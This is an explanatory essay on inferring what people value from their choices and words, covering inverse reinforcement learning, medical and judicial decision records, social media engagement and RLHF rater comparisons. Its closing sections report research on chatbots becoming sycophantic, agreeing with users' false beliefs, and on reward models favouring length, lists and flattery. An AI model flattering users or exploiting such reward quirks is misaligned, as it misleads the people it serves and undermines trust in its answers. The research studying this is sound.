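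If her choice depends on the situation, such as whether her children are watching, the observer copies her last choice in the same situation. The limit becomes the number of situations plus f(T), because the observer may have to guess blindly once in each. An observer who wants a single final answer can take the genre they guessed most often, which loses little per evening in the long run. So a count of choices is a decent guide to what a no-regret learner likes best. The commuter who takes the slower bus on 73 mornings out of 100 is not such a learner, because her average loss never shrinks.

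No method can recover how much better the best option is than the others. Suppose the viewer picks thrillers on the first evening and never watches anything else. She has no regret if thrillers are worth 1 and everything else is worth 0, or if she likes all genres equally. She behaves the same way in both cases, so the observer makes the same estimates in both. In at least one case, the average error of those estimates is at least half the distance between the two reward functions, no matter how long she keeps watching.

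This matters when circumstances change. If no thriller is available, a service that has learned only her favorite genre can't predict whether she would prefer a comedy or a western. Abdel Sadek and colleagues accept that finding the best option may not be very useful in practice, because they want reward functions that still produce sensible behavior in a new environment.

### Averaging past choices

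The noisily rational viewer reveals more because she never entirely stops choosing the other genres. The observer works out what share of her past choices went to each genre, then finds the rewards that would produce those shares:

reward of a genre = (1/β) × (ln of its share − average ln share over all genres) + a constant

Her early exploration distorts the shares, but the distortion shrinks as the record grows. Suppose β = 1 and she values thrillers 1 unit more than comedies. For the first 100 evenings she believes they are equally good and picks each half the time. Then she discovers her real tastes and picks thrillers 73 percent of the time. The observer would estimate the gap in value at about 0 after 100 evenings, 0.89 after 1,000 and 0.99 after 10,000.

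The observer's error comes partly from chance variation in the learner's choices and partly from her early mistakes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that if her accumulated mistakes grow like the square root of T, they add no more to the observer's total error in the long run than chance does. This guarantee holds only after she has tried every option at least once, which could take years with a large catalog, and it is weaker for options she rarely picks. It also assumes β is known.

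Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture that some method can predict how often a noisily rational learner would choose each option once she knew her tastes, with a total error that grows no faster than β times the square root of T times the number of options. They conjecture a similar limit for choices that depend on the situation. Proving these limits would also yield guarantees about finding her best option. The averaging result already gives a partial guarantee, because if every estimated reward is within e of the truth, the option with the highest estimate is at most 2e worse than the best. The conjectured limits would be stronger, since they would hold from the first evening and not weaken for options she rarely picks.

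Both models assume that the viewer is discovering tastes she had from the start. If she acquires a taste for thrillers by watching them, her record includes choices made under different reward functions, and neither result applies.

### Many people who each know a little

A successful learner eventually does about as well as she can. Sometimes nobody in the data reaches that point, although different people know different things. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) show how an observer can combine these people's behavior if they all share one reward function.

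Suppose 80 people choose A, 20 choose B and nobody chooses C. An observer who pools these choices and assumes noisy rationality infers that A is better than B by 1.39/β. In the approach of Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, the researcher instead sets a limit on how far each person's choice can fall short of the best option. If the limit is 0.1 for everyone, the choices of A rule out every reward function under which another option beats A by more than 0.1, and the choices of B do the same for B. The remaining reward functions form the feasible reward set. In all of them A and B differ by at most 0.1, and in some C is slightly better than both.

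Each additional person can only remove candidate reward functions. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues prove that the remaining set comes close to the right one if people's behavior, or some mixture of it, comes close to the best behavior. They also prove that the same result holds without any near-optimal person, provided that under every seriously wrong reward function, someone in the data would fall short of the best behavior by more than the declared limit. This requires the declared limits to be nearly exact, because a person well within her limit rules out very little.

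In one experiment, simulated walkers crossed a grid with 20 portals that moved them to other squares. Each walker knew about one portal and planned as if the others did not exist. The researchers measured how far the truly best behavior fell short of optimal under the inferred reward function, so 0 is a perfect score. With their method, the shortfall dropped from 0.389 with one walker to 0.043 with 20. With a maximum-entropy method, it barely changed, from 0.564 to 0.550, because the method fitted the walkers' pooled behavior, including their mistakes.

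The limits have to come from outside the data, because how far a person falls short depends on the reward function the observer is trying to find. A limit that is too strict can exclude the true reward function, and one that is too loose excludes almost nothing. If nobody knows the limits, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them gradually while checking the results. A reward function that values everything equally also satisfies any limit, a problem that Ng and Russell's method shared. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues get around this by choosing the candidate under which people most outperform a policy assumed to be much worse. Still, unlike noisy rationality, their approach does not force the observer to conclude that the commuter prefers the bus just because she takes it more often.

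### What the doctor saw

The economists' version of noisy rationality allows for facts that only the person choosing can see, such as the commuter's sore knee. In Rawat and Rust's derivation, the amounts these facts add to each option's value follow a lopsided bell curve called the Gumbel distribution, and 1/β measures how widely they vary. But the derivation assumes that the hidden amounts at one decision are unrelated to those at the next. That assumption can fail in a hospital, where something the doctor knows about a patient but never writes down can affect every decision during the stay.

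Suppose treatment A is best for the quarter of patients with low blood pressure, and treatment B is best for everyone else. Doctors check each patient's blood pressure and always choose correctly, but the record omits it. Standard IRL would infer that B is better and that a quarter of the decisions were mistakes. A machine acting on that inference would give B to everyone, including the patients who need A. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) give this example in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and point out that the same data also fit doctors who made no mistakes. Which explanation we prefer depends on whether we trust the record or the doctors, and Benac and colleagues choose to trust the doctors.

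They then look for the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the doctors' choices look optimal. Their program does not try to reconstruct the missing blood pressure. It represents whatever is missing as an adjustment to the reward function for each patient, in two stages:

1. The program fits one shared reward function to all patients, using only what the record contains.
2. It freezes that function and gives each patient bonuses or penalties for particular treatments in particular conditions, keeping them as small as it can while making the recorded treatments likely.

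In the example, patients with low blood pressure would need a bonus for A large enough to overcome B's advantage, and the others would need very little. Because the shared function is frozen, the adjustments account only for what the record can't explain. Their average size then measures how much relevant information may be missing.

Benac and colleagues first tested this on simulated travelers who knew which way to turn when the observer did not. The average adjustment was 1.2 when one hidden fact governed one turn, 1.1 when one fact governed two turns, and 2.7 when two independent facts governed two turns. The adjustment therefore increased with the amount of hidden information, not the number of turns.

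The researchers then used a cancer simulator with monthly chemotherapy decisions. They also used the records of 1,684 real intensive-care stays by patients with low blood pressure at a Boston hospital, where doctors could give a drug that raises blood pressure, fluids, both or neither. They hid some of the information in both the simulated and the real records from the program.

| Data | What the program saw | Treatments matched without adjustments | Treatments matched with adjustments | Average adjustment |
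|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer simulator | All but one measurement | 93.7% | 97.7% | 0.54 |
| Cancer simulator | Time and two tissue measurements | 91.7% | 97.2% | 0.91 |
| Cancer simulator | Time only | 87.9% | 96.3% | 1.65 |
| Intensive care | Full record | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |
| Intensive care | Time and weak predictors | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
| Intensive care | Time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |

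The match of about 90 percent in intensive care is weak evidence that the doctors chose well, because the program fitted each patient's adjustment to the same treatments it then matched. With large enough adjustments, it could match any record. Comparing the adjustments within each data set is more informative. In intensive care, adding weak predictors barely changed the average adjustment, while adding the full record cut it by more than half. The remaining average adjustment of 5.63 could reflect what doctors noticed at the bedside, differences between doctors, or mistakes. The method can't separate these because it assumes that the doctors were close to optimal.

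### Errors that more information would not remove

Rambachan (2021), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, shows how general this difficulty is by studying judges who decide whether to release defendants before trial. If any characteristic of a defendant may affect what a judge wants, or if detained defendants might have behaved in any way if released, then every pattern of decisions is consistent with accurate beliefs about risk.

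To detect mistakes, Rambachan assumes that some characteristics, such as earlier missed court dates, matter to judges only as evidence of risk. New York City assigns judges to cases almost at random, so the outcomes of defendants released by lenient judges put limits on how often those detained by strict judges would have missed court. If the people a judge releases miss court more often than the people she detains could have, she has misjudged the risk, whatever else she saw in the courtroom. By this test, at least 20 percent of the city's judges made systematic mistakes between 2008 and 2013.

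Missing information and real error can also occur together. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, studied 246,265 emergency visits to a top-ranked hospital. They trained a program to predict which patients would test positive for a blocked artery, and found that doctors had left many apparently high-risk patients untested. Some of this disagreement arose because the doctors had information the program lacked. When they added electrocardiograms to the program's data for the patients who had them, the predicted risk fell for all of the highest-risk untested patients.

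But doctors also failed to test some patients who were in danger. In the highest of ten risk groups, 15.6 percent of untested patients died or had another serious heart problem within 30 days, far above the 2 percent at which clinical guidelines call for considering a test. High-risk patients who happened to arrive during the shifts when doctors tested most often were about a third less likely to die within a year than those who arrived during the shifts when doctors tested least often. The doctors seem to have judged risk too simply, since the model that best predicted whom they tested used 49 variables, while the model that best predicted who had a blockage used 224.

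These were practicing doctors at a leading hospital, so experience had evidently not removed the error. An observer who copied such a doctor's last decision would copy her mistake. Averaging her decisions would recover her mistaken estimate of what testing is worth, and more patients would only make that recovery more precise. The method of Benac and colleagues would turn the mistake into an adjustment and treat it as missing information.

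Mullainathan and Obermeyer could identify the error because they had a record of what happened to the patients and could assume that doctors want to prevent deaths. An observer can't make a similar assumption about the prison guard. If a record of his nights left out the inspector's visits, sharing his bread would look like an occasional slip. Adding the visits would explain why he shares it, and an observer who assumed that the guard chooses almost optimally would conclude that he values the blows.

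## Choices against words: lottery decisions and social media feeds

The simplest way to find out what the commuter or the diner values would be to ask her. Economists call her answer a stated preference. Answers are also actions, so Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies. But people answer questions in different circumstances than when they make choices, so their answers may contain different errors.

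When a person's words and choices conflict, an observer has to decide how much weight to give each. Research on lotteries seems to favor choices, while research on social media seems to favor words.

### Choosing lotteries and explaining how to choose

In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) had 267 American adults choose between two lotteries 13 times, with the average payment and other statistics on the screen. Each person then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices on her behalf, and could look back at her own choices while writing. Finally, she made 13 new choices, without knowing that the researchers would compare them with the agents' choices. A bonus depended on one decision drawn at random from her new choices or the agents', so she had a reason to choose carefully and write useful instructions.

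The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic. Each person had one agent that received only her first 13 choices and another that received only her instructions. On average, the agents given choices matched 74 percent of the new choices, and those given instructions matched 71 percent. The difference is small but unlikely to be due to chance. An agent given no information about the person matched 65 percent, so the instructions added six percentage points and the choices added nine.

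Two choices were enough to match the instructions if they came from pairs that were hard to compare or that tested for a pattern described below. Two choices from easy pairs brought the figure to only 68 percent, presumably because most people choose the same way when one lottery is clearly better.

The instructions did worse largely because people had trouble putting their preferences into words. When Ellis and Huang had Claude write instructions based on each person's 13 choices, agents following those instructions matched 73 percent, so words can carry about as much information as the choices. Claude's instructions averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for people's own. But Claude's text described the choices, so its success doesn't show that a person's own account of her aims would predict equally well if she expressed it better.

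People were also poor judges of which method suited them. The choices worked better for 46 percent of them and the instructions for 28 percent, with the rest tied. Each person had to pick one of their two agents to decide for them. Leaving out the ties, 56 percent picked the agent that matched them better, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance.

### The Allais pattern

The choices had the largest advantage for people who showed a pattern that the French economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. Someone offered either $30 for certain or an 80 percent chance of $40 may take the $30. If both probabilities are divided by four, the choice is between a 25 percent chance of $30 and a 20 percent chance of $40, and people who took the certain $30 often switch to the gamble on $40.

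Expected utility theory, the standard economic account of choice under risk, rules out this switch. It says that a person multiplies the utility u of each prize by its probability and picks the option with the higher total. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, her first choice means that

u($30) > 0.8 × u($40)

Dividing both sides by four gives 0.25 × u($30) > 0.2 × u($40), so she should still prefer the chance of $30.

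People's preferences can also switch when a prize shared by two options is removed. Someone might prefer a certain $30 to a lottery with a 20 percent chance of $40, a 75 percent chance of $30 and a 5 percent chance of nothing. Both options include a 75 percent chance of $30. Replacing that shared part with nothing leaves the same pair as before, a 25 percent chance of $30 or a 20 percent chance of $40. Under expected utility theory, the shared part cancels out, so removing it should not change their preference, but it often does.

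Ellis and Huang counted how many such switches each person made, in either direction, with a maximum of four. For people who made none, the two kinds of agent did about equally well. Each additional switch lowered the match rate by 4.1 points for agents with the instructions and by 2.6 points for agents with the choices.

One possible explanation is that people who depart from expected utility theory have more to describe. Someone who follows the theory only has to explain how much she values different amounts of money, while someone who doesn't may also have to explain how she treats probabilities, for instance that she gives extra weight to certainty. Her choices reflect both, even if she can't describe them.

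### When a repeated mistake counts as a preference

The switches may also be mistakes, and the agents given the choices may have done better because they learned to repeat them. The experiment cannot rule this out because it measured success against later choices. By that measure, anything a person does reliably counts as her preference, even if it is an error.

The commuter who wants to arrive early but takes the slower bus on 73 mornings out of 100 shows the problem more clearly. Suppose she tells one agent to get her to work as early as possible and gives another only her travel record. The second agent picks the bus every day and matches 73 of her next 100 choices, while the first picks the bicycle and matches 27. The measure used in the lottery experiment would rate the second agent higher, even though it makes her late.

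This matters less for lotteries than for commuting, since there is no correct taste for risk. People also seem to have made few gross errors. On the easy pairs, the agents given people's choices matched 99 percent of later decisions. On the pairs that tested for Allais patterns, they matched only 70 percent, and nobody knows how much of what they learned there was taste and how much was error. The experiment shows which kind of evidence better predicts what people will choose. To find out which better reflects their values, researchers could show people where they switched and ask whether they would change either choice.

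Ellis and Huang recognize that a person's true preferences may be unclear when her words and choices differ because she gives too much weight to the present or wants to make a good impression. Both can happen on social media.

### The impulsive and the reflective user

Social media companies usually rank posts by how likely a user is to click, reply or keep watching. This treats engagement as a revealed preference. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares such a company to a party host who notices that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. She may want more, or she may hope he will put the bowl somewhere else. If the bowl had held salad, he could refill it without this doubt.

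In their model, a user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. If a post appeals to the impulsive self, she moves on to the next one without deciding to. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. Her behavior depends on four quantities:

- v is the average value of a post to her reflective self while she still wants to see more.
- W is the value of what she could otherwise do in the time a post takes.
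- q is the probability, after each post, that she still wants more.
- p is the probability that a post hooks her impulsive self. Kleinberg and colleagues call this the content's "moreishness".

On average she wants to see 1 ÷ (1 − q) posts. Once she has had enough, she sees another p ÷ (1 − p) before she gets away. Therefore

posts seen = 1 ÷ (1 − q) + p ÷ (1 − p)

net value to her = (v − W) ÷ (1 − q) − pW ÷ (1 − p)

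Some invented numbers, with v = 2 and W = 1, show what can go wrong:

| Feed | p | Posts she wants | Posts she sees | Net value to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Harder to leave | 0.8 | 10 | 14 | 6 |
| Much harder to leave | 0.9 | 10 | 19 | 1 |
| More interesting | 0 | 19 | 19 | 19 |

A company that measures only average visit length cannot distinguish the last two feeds, even though the user has an excellent time on one and gets almost nothing out of the other.

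Like Beth, the diner who took a detour around the doughnut shop, the reflective self is sophisticated, in that she knows how long she is likely to stay once she opens the app. If p rises above about 0.91, she expects opening the app to leave her worse off, so she stops using it. A company that keeps making the original feed harder to leave would therefore see engagement rise steadily until she quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the company can change only p, the feed with the most engagement is worth nothing to her.

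In the model, higher engagement can sometimes mean that users are better off. Posts that are harder to leave may also be more valuable, and then users benefit from rising engagement up to a point. If no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value, maximizing engagement is also nearly the best a company can do for its users.

But the model cannot show that the reflective self is right. Kleinberg and colleagues treat its preferences as the person's "actual" ones, and when they calculate a post's net value, they leave out any utility the post gives the impulsive self. Favoring the reflective self is a normative assumption, like the one Evans and colleagues made about the diner.

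### An audit of Twitter

Engagement and stated wishes can also diverge in practice. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) studied 806 Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking algorithm would have shown each user. For comparison, the researchers collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Each user then saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether she wanted to see tweets like it.

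The tweets that the algorithm selected expressed more anger than the most recent tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations, a unit based on how much the answers normally vary. They also expressed more hostility toward the reader's political opponents or allies, by 0.24 standard deviations, and worsened readers' opinion of their opponents by 0.17.

Overall, users said they wanted the algorithm's tweets slightly more than the most recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they wanted its selection of political tweets less, by 0.18. Twitter's internal tests had found that people spend more time on the platform when tweets are ranked by engagement than when they see the most recent ones. Engagement was thus a weak but not misleading guide to what users said they wanted overall, and a poor guide to which political tweets they wanted.

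Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each user from the ten tweets that user had rated highest. These feeds contained less anger and political hostility than the algorithm's, almost entirely because they had fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility toward the user's own side. Hostility toward the other side stayed about the same. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per user to choose from, half of them picked by the algorithm, so a larger pool might have contained civil tweets from the other side that users would have welcomed.

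*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) suggests that some kinds of engagement are better evidence than others. The researchers collected the feeds of 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) in the fall of 2024. Participants reported their personal values, such as tradition or caring for others, and a language model identified the values that posts expressed. The researchers then calculated correlations, which run from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

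Posts from accounts that people followed correlated moderately with their stated values, at 0.30 on average. The values the algorithm promoted from among those posts correlated slightly negatively with people's stated values, at −0.15. The mismatch was larger for Democrats than for Republicans, and in a second sample the algorithm slightly favored Republicans' values.

People's likes and reposts correlated with their stated values, at 0.22 to 0.41 depending on the action and the party. Their replies hardly did, at −0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans. This makes sense if people often reply to argue. X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times as much weight as a predicted like, so its algorithm may treat arguments as a sign of enjoyment and show people more posts that provoke them. Epstein and colleagues have not tested whether this causes the mismatch, and their data on individual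 behavior include only 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people.

### Young adults design a news feed

*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) looked at how people explain the gap. Young American adults spent a minute scrolling through a mock feed of eight posts, then divided ten coins among eight other posts of the same kinds according to how much they wanted to see similar posts in an ideal feed. They gave more coins to posts from reliable sources, but they did not interact with such posts more often in the mock feed.

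The researchers interviewed 20 people who had given low-quality news at most one of ten coins and then interacted with it. They screened out four people who showed no such gap between their coin choices and their behavior, so the interviews cannot show how common the gap is. Giving one coin also expresses a weak wish to see such posts rather than a refusal, so clicking on one doesn't necessarily contradict that choice.

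In the interviews, each person chose one of three fictional users, such as a young conservative, and arranged up to 15 posts into an ideal feed for that user. These feeds resembled a ranking by total engagement less than randomly ordered feeds did. Most participants prioritized accuracy and a balance of views, and preferred their own feeds to the engagement ranking. Two deliberately imitated a company trying to hold people's attention. Another two wanted a trustworthy feed but did not know the news sources well enough to build one, and ended up favoring attention-grabbing posts.

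Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia used fictional users because people may give respectable answers when they describe their own wishes. The drawback is that participants were saying what somebody else ought to read. A person may think a student should get balanced news and still prefer jokes and gossip in her own feed.

### Why the studies seem to disagree

The lottery experiment and the feed studies used opposite standards of success. Ellis and Huang tested both words and earlier choices against later choices, which gave earlier choices an advantage. Words had the advantage in the feed studies because Milli and colleagues judged feeds by what users said about the tweets. If they had judged the feeds by how long people stayed on Twitter, engagement ranking would have scored better.

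The tasks also differed in speed and difficulty. People chose between lotteries slowly and deliberately, with the relevant statistics on the screen, but had to invent a general rule when writing instructions. Twitter users acted quickly, but the question they answered was easy, since they only had to say whether they wanted more tweets like the one in front of them. The results are therefore compatible with the more modest conclusion that people give better evidence when they consider a specific case without hurrying, whether they respond with a choice or with words.

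### Discarding choices made under suspect conditions

One response to conflicting evidence is to keep relying on people's choices but ignore those they make in bad conditions. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) describes each choice by the available options and an "ancillary condition". An ancillary condition is a feature of the situation, such as the time of the decision or which option is the default, that may affect what a person picks but that an adviser would not count as a reason for the choice.

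Their basic rule is that X is better than Y for a person if she never chooses Y when X is available. Suppose that at breakfast a social media user picks a long article over a furious argument, and at midnight she picks the argument. The rule then ranks neither above the other. To rank them, an observer has to exclude one of the choices, for example by judging that she was too tired at midnight to choose well.

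Under the rule, the Allais pattern contains no conflict. A person who takes a certain $30 over an 80 percent chance of $40, and later a 20 percent chance of $40 over a 25 percent chance of $30, has chosen from two different pairs. If she always chooses this way, both choices count as her preferences. They conflict only if the observer also requires them to fit expected utility theory.

The rule is cautious because it never overrules a person who always chooses the same way, but this also means it cannot detect an error she makes every time. If the commuter took the slower bus every morning, the rule would rank the bus above the bicycle.

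An observer who excludes some choices must also make a judgment that can't be based on the choices alone. Bernheim and Rangel discuss conflicts like the one that arose when the grocery customers swapped items on delivery day. Some people would trust the advance choice, while others would trust the later one because they think a person can properly appreciate a reward only when it is in front of her. "Choice patterns alone cannot resolve that controversy," they write. An observer could ask the person which choice she stands by, but would then be relying on her words.

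Social media adds a further difficulty because people make almost every choice there under conditions that a company has arranged to hold their attention. An observer who excluded all of these choices would have little left. The findings of Epstein and colleagues suggest the less drastic approach of keeping likes and reposts but discounting replies. But they identified replies as suspect by comparing them with people's stated values.

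### Trusting reflective statements

Another approach is to help people think carefully and then believe what they say. This comes close to what the economist John Harsanyi called true preferences, meaning what a person would want with full information, careful reasoning and a calm mind. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia concede that true preferences may be impossible to determine, but argue that what people say after having time to reflect is a better guide to them than behavior.

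Blair, Larson and Law built a system that encourages such reflection (*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, 2025). In their first study, 21 people watched simulated characters pick apples in neighboring orchards and explained whether one of them was behaving respectfully. A language model guessed which features of the behavior mattered to each person, suggested others the person might have overlooked, and asked for a response. It then asked about the example it was least sure of. A second language model read the whole conversation and judged new examples on the person's behalf.

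This model's predictions matched people's own judgments 68 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for a version without the reflective questions. The figures give equal weight to respectful and disrespectful cases, so guessing would score 50 percent. In a second study, nine people decided whom a self-driving car should endanger in an unavoidable accident. The reflective version scored 65 percent in that study, and the other version scored 53 percent.

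The conversations did not always beat choices. In the car study, a small neural network trained on 30 of a person's own decisions reached 79 percent, while a similar network in the orchard study reached only 59 percent. The conversations covered four examples in the orchard study and six in the car study, so talking to people may be most useful when they can judge only a few cases.

A more serious concern is that the conversation may change the values it is supposed to uncover. In the orchard study, several participants said the system's suggestions had changed their idea of respect. Blair and colleagues see this as a benefit of reflection. But the test used judgments that participants gave after the conversation. If the system had talked someone into a new definition of respect, its record of the conversation would help it predict her later judgments and raise its score. The test cannot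 distinguish this from helping her discover what she already thought.

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) argues that this problem is general. It cites decades of research in which people's preferences depended on how the question was asked. For example, people view a medical treatment more favorably when told how many patients survive than when told how many die, although the two figures contain the same information. On this view, people partly form their preferences while answering, so a different conversation could have produced different ones.

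People may also misreport preferences they do have. They may want to look thoughtful, or believe flattering things about themselves that their behavior doesn't support. Someone who says she wants more science news but never reads any may be giving in to temptation every day, or she may just like the idea of being a person who reads it. The lottery experiment showed that even people with a financial reason to describe their preferences well can leave out a lot.

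A considered answer can also be unkind. Milli and colleagues discuss earlier research on Facebook in which ranking by engagement showed people more posts from their own racial or religious group, and ranking by stated preference showed them fewer. In their own data, however, stated preferences favored the reader's political side and did not remove hostility toward the other side. They suggest that political bias may be partly deliberate. If so, asking people to reflect would not remove it.

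### Treating words and choices as noisy evidence

An observer can also avoid choosing between words and behavior by treating both as imperfect signs of one hidden reward function. If the errors in the two are independent, Bayes' rule gives

P(values | behavior, words) ∝ P(behavior | values) × P(words | values) × P(values)

Suppose a user clicks on an angry post and then says that she doesn't want such posts. The observer starts out thinking it equally likely that she values them or not. He assumes that she would click with a probability of 90 percent if she valued the post and 60 percent if she didn't, because angry posts hook people. He also assumes that she would say she didn't want such posts with a probability of 20 percent if she valued them and 80 percent if she didn't. The probability that she values angry posts is then

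(0.9 × 0.2) ÷ (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8) ≈ 27 percent

The result changes if he makes different assumptions about her errors:

| What the observer assumes | Probability that she values angry posts |
|---|---|
| Angry posts hook people, and most answers are honest | 27% |
| People who don't value a post click on it only 10 percent of the time | 69% |
| Angry posts hook people, and most people deny liking them (70 percent of those who do and 90 percent of those who don't) | 54% |

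The evidence is the same in each row, so his conclusion depends on what he assumes about error. He cannot learn which assumptions are right just by collecting more clicks and answers, for the reason Armstrong and Mindermann gave.

Companies also have far more clicks than survey answers. Under the assumptions in the first row, ten clicks on ten angry posts would raise the probability from 27 to about 94 percent if the observer counted each click as separate evidence. But if the same weakness draws her in every time, the tenth click adds little evidence beyond the first. This is another case of systematic error, and if the observer still counts each click separately, enough of them will outweigh any answer she gives.

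Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using the scarce answers to learn how to interpret the plentiful clicks. A company could ask users how satisfied they were after visits of different lengths. If satisfaction rises with the length of a visit, engagement is probably a reasonable guide for that kind of content. If it rises and then falls, the content is probably valuable but hard to leave. The company could also insert a suggested break into the feed. If many users left at that point, that would suggest they had stayed on impulse.

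This method uses each kind of evidence for what it does best, and it can show that engagement is a good guide for science videos and a bad one for celebrity gossip. But it judges clicks by the survey, so the objections to trusting people's statements apply to it too. Kleinberg and colleagues leave open how best to combine the two. Kanwal and Tran's objection also applies, because the method assumes one hidden reward function that stays the same while people click and answer. If a person's preferences differ from moment to moment, or form as she answers, the method will average measurements of different quantities.

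AI agents already combine words and choices without an explicit rule. Ellis and Huang gave an agent both a person's choices and her instructions in cases where the two led to different predictions. The agent followed the instructions 67 percent of the time when it ran on Claude and 49 percent of the time when it ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Ellis and Huang think the difference may come from training, since Anthropic's methods put more emphasis on a user's stated goals and OpenAI's rely on people's comparisons of chatbot answers, but they did not test this. A person could therefore give both models the same choices and instructions, without saying which to trust, and get different decisions.

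## Ratings of chatbot answers: what a preferred answer reveals

Most companies that build chatbots rely heavily on human comparisons of answers to train them, as Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale note in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026). Paid raters usually make these comparisons, choosing between two answers to a question that somebody else may have asked. They choose more slowly than people click on a social media feed, but their choices still reflect both their values and their mistakes.

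### From a rater's choice to a trained chatbot

In RLHF, engineers fit a reward model to the raters' choices and then adjust the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers more often. A penalty keeps the chatbot from moving too far from its earlier behavior.

The reward model assumes the rater is roughly rational, because its Bradley-Terry formula describes someone who usually picks the better answer and sometimes errs at random. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, add that the method assumes the rater has a preference between the answers and that the task captures it. They think these assumptions are reasonable when one answer is clearly better, but doubtful when raters have to judge whether an answer is harmful or politically neutral.

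Suppose a user writes that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon and asks why its builders made it so wide. One answer praises the observation and invents a reason. The other says that nobody can see the wall from the Moon. If raters prefer the flattering answer 60 percent of the time, the reward model scores it higher by

ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4) ≈ 0.41

After 100 comparisons, the gap could plausibly be anywhere between 0 and 0.8, so an engineer might still doubt which answer raters favor. After 10,000 comparisons, the range is 0.37 to 0.45, which removes that doubt, but the answer raters favor is still the wrong one.

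Training the chatbot on these scores makes the problem worse. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, study sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with users who are wrong. They start from a standard result about the ideal outcome of this training:

probability after training ∝ probability before training × exp(k × score)

where k measures how hard the engineers push for high scores. If the chatbot gave the flattering answer 30 percent of the time before training, the formula gives 39 percent with k = 1, 76 percent with k = 5 and 96 percent with k = 10. A modest lean among raters has become almost a fixed habit of the chatbot. The increase would be small if the chatbot had hardly ever flattered anyone to begin with, because training of this kind reweights answers that the chatbot already gives.

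The analysis assumes a reward model fitted to unlimited data, so collecting more comparisons of the same kind cannot solve the problem. To see how often it arises, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions, added a user's mistaken belief to each, and had public reward models score 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. On the rest, the corrections scored higher, and choosing the best-scoring of several drafts made the chatbot more truthful.

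### Raters who like to hear that the user is right

Raters might prefer answers that agree with the user because agreement seems kind, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that shared mistakes matter most when the person who wrote the question also judges the answers. Experiments with users have mostly examined the appeal of agreement itself.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments. In one, 804 people read about a personal conflict in which members of an online forum had judged the narrator to be in the wrong, then read a chatbot's answer that sided with either the narrator or the forum. In the other, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either affirmed what they had done or did not. In both, people rated the affirming answers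 about 9 percent higher in quality. These answers also left people more convinced that they, or the narrator, had been right, and 10 to 28 percent less willing to apologize or make amends.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of one chatbot. When a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong answer, the version told to put accuracy before agreement finished with the right answer 81.9 percent of the time, compared with 59.6 percent for the version without special instructions and 8.7 percent for a strongly agreeable version. But when 200 people each discussed three policy questions with one of the versions, the accuracy-first version received the lowest ratings for respect and satisfaction. It averaged 3.76 out of 5 for satisfaction, compared with 4.41 for the version without special instructions.

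Those people may have disliked its manner more than its disagreement, since the instructions changed both. They also discussed questions of opinion, so they did not knowingly choose falsehood over truth. The strongly agreeable version did no better with them than the ordinary one, which suggests that agreement appeals to people only up to a point. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) similarly reports that people trusted a chatbot more when it offered moderate support than when it was critical, but that heavy flattery lowered their trust.

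All this is good evidence that agreement can raise a rating without making an answer better. It is weaker evidence about paid raters, who usually have no personal stake in the conversation.

### Length, lists and confidence

Longer answers often win, but they may also contain more useful information. To separate the two, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, had a language model rewrite answers to create pairs that differed mainly in one feature: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. For each feature, they had three people judge each of 100 pairs and compared the majority's choice with the scores of four reward models.

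The reward models scored the padded version higher in 60.1 percent of pairs and the list version higher in 89.5 percent. People mostly preferred lists too, but on jargon and vagueness the reward models differed from the human majority more than half the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues then examined a sample of the models' training data and found that when only one of two answers contained jargon, raters had chosen that answer 54.4 percent of the time. A reward model can therefore strongly favor a feature that raters favored only slightly or not at all. Part of what looks like human error comes from how the reward model is fitted, because a network that predicts choices can rely on any surface feature that happens to correlate with being chosen.

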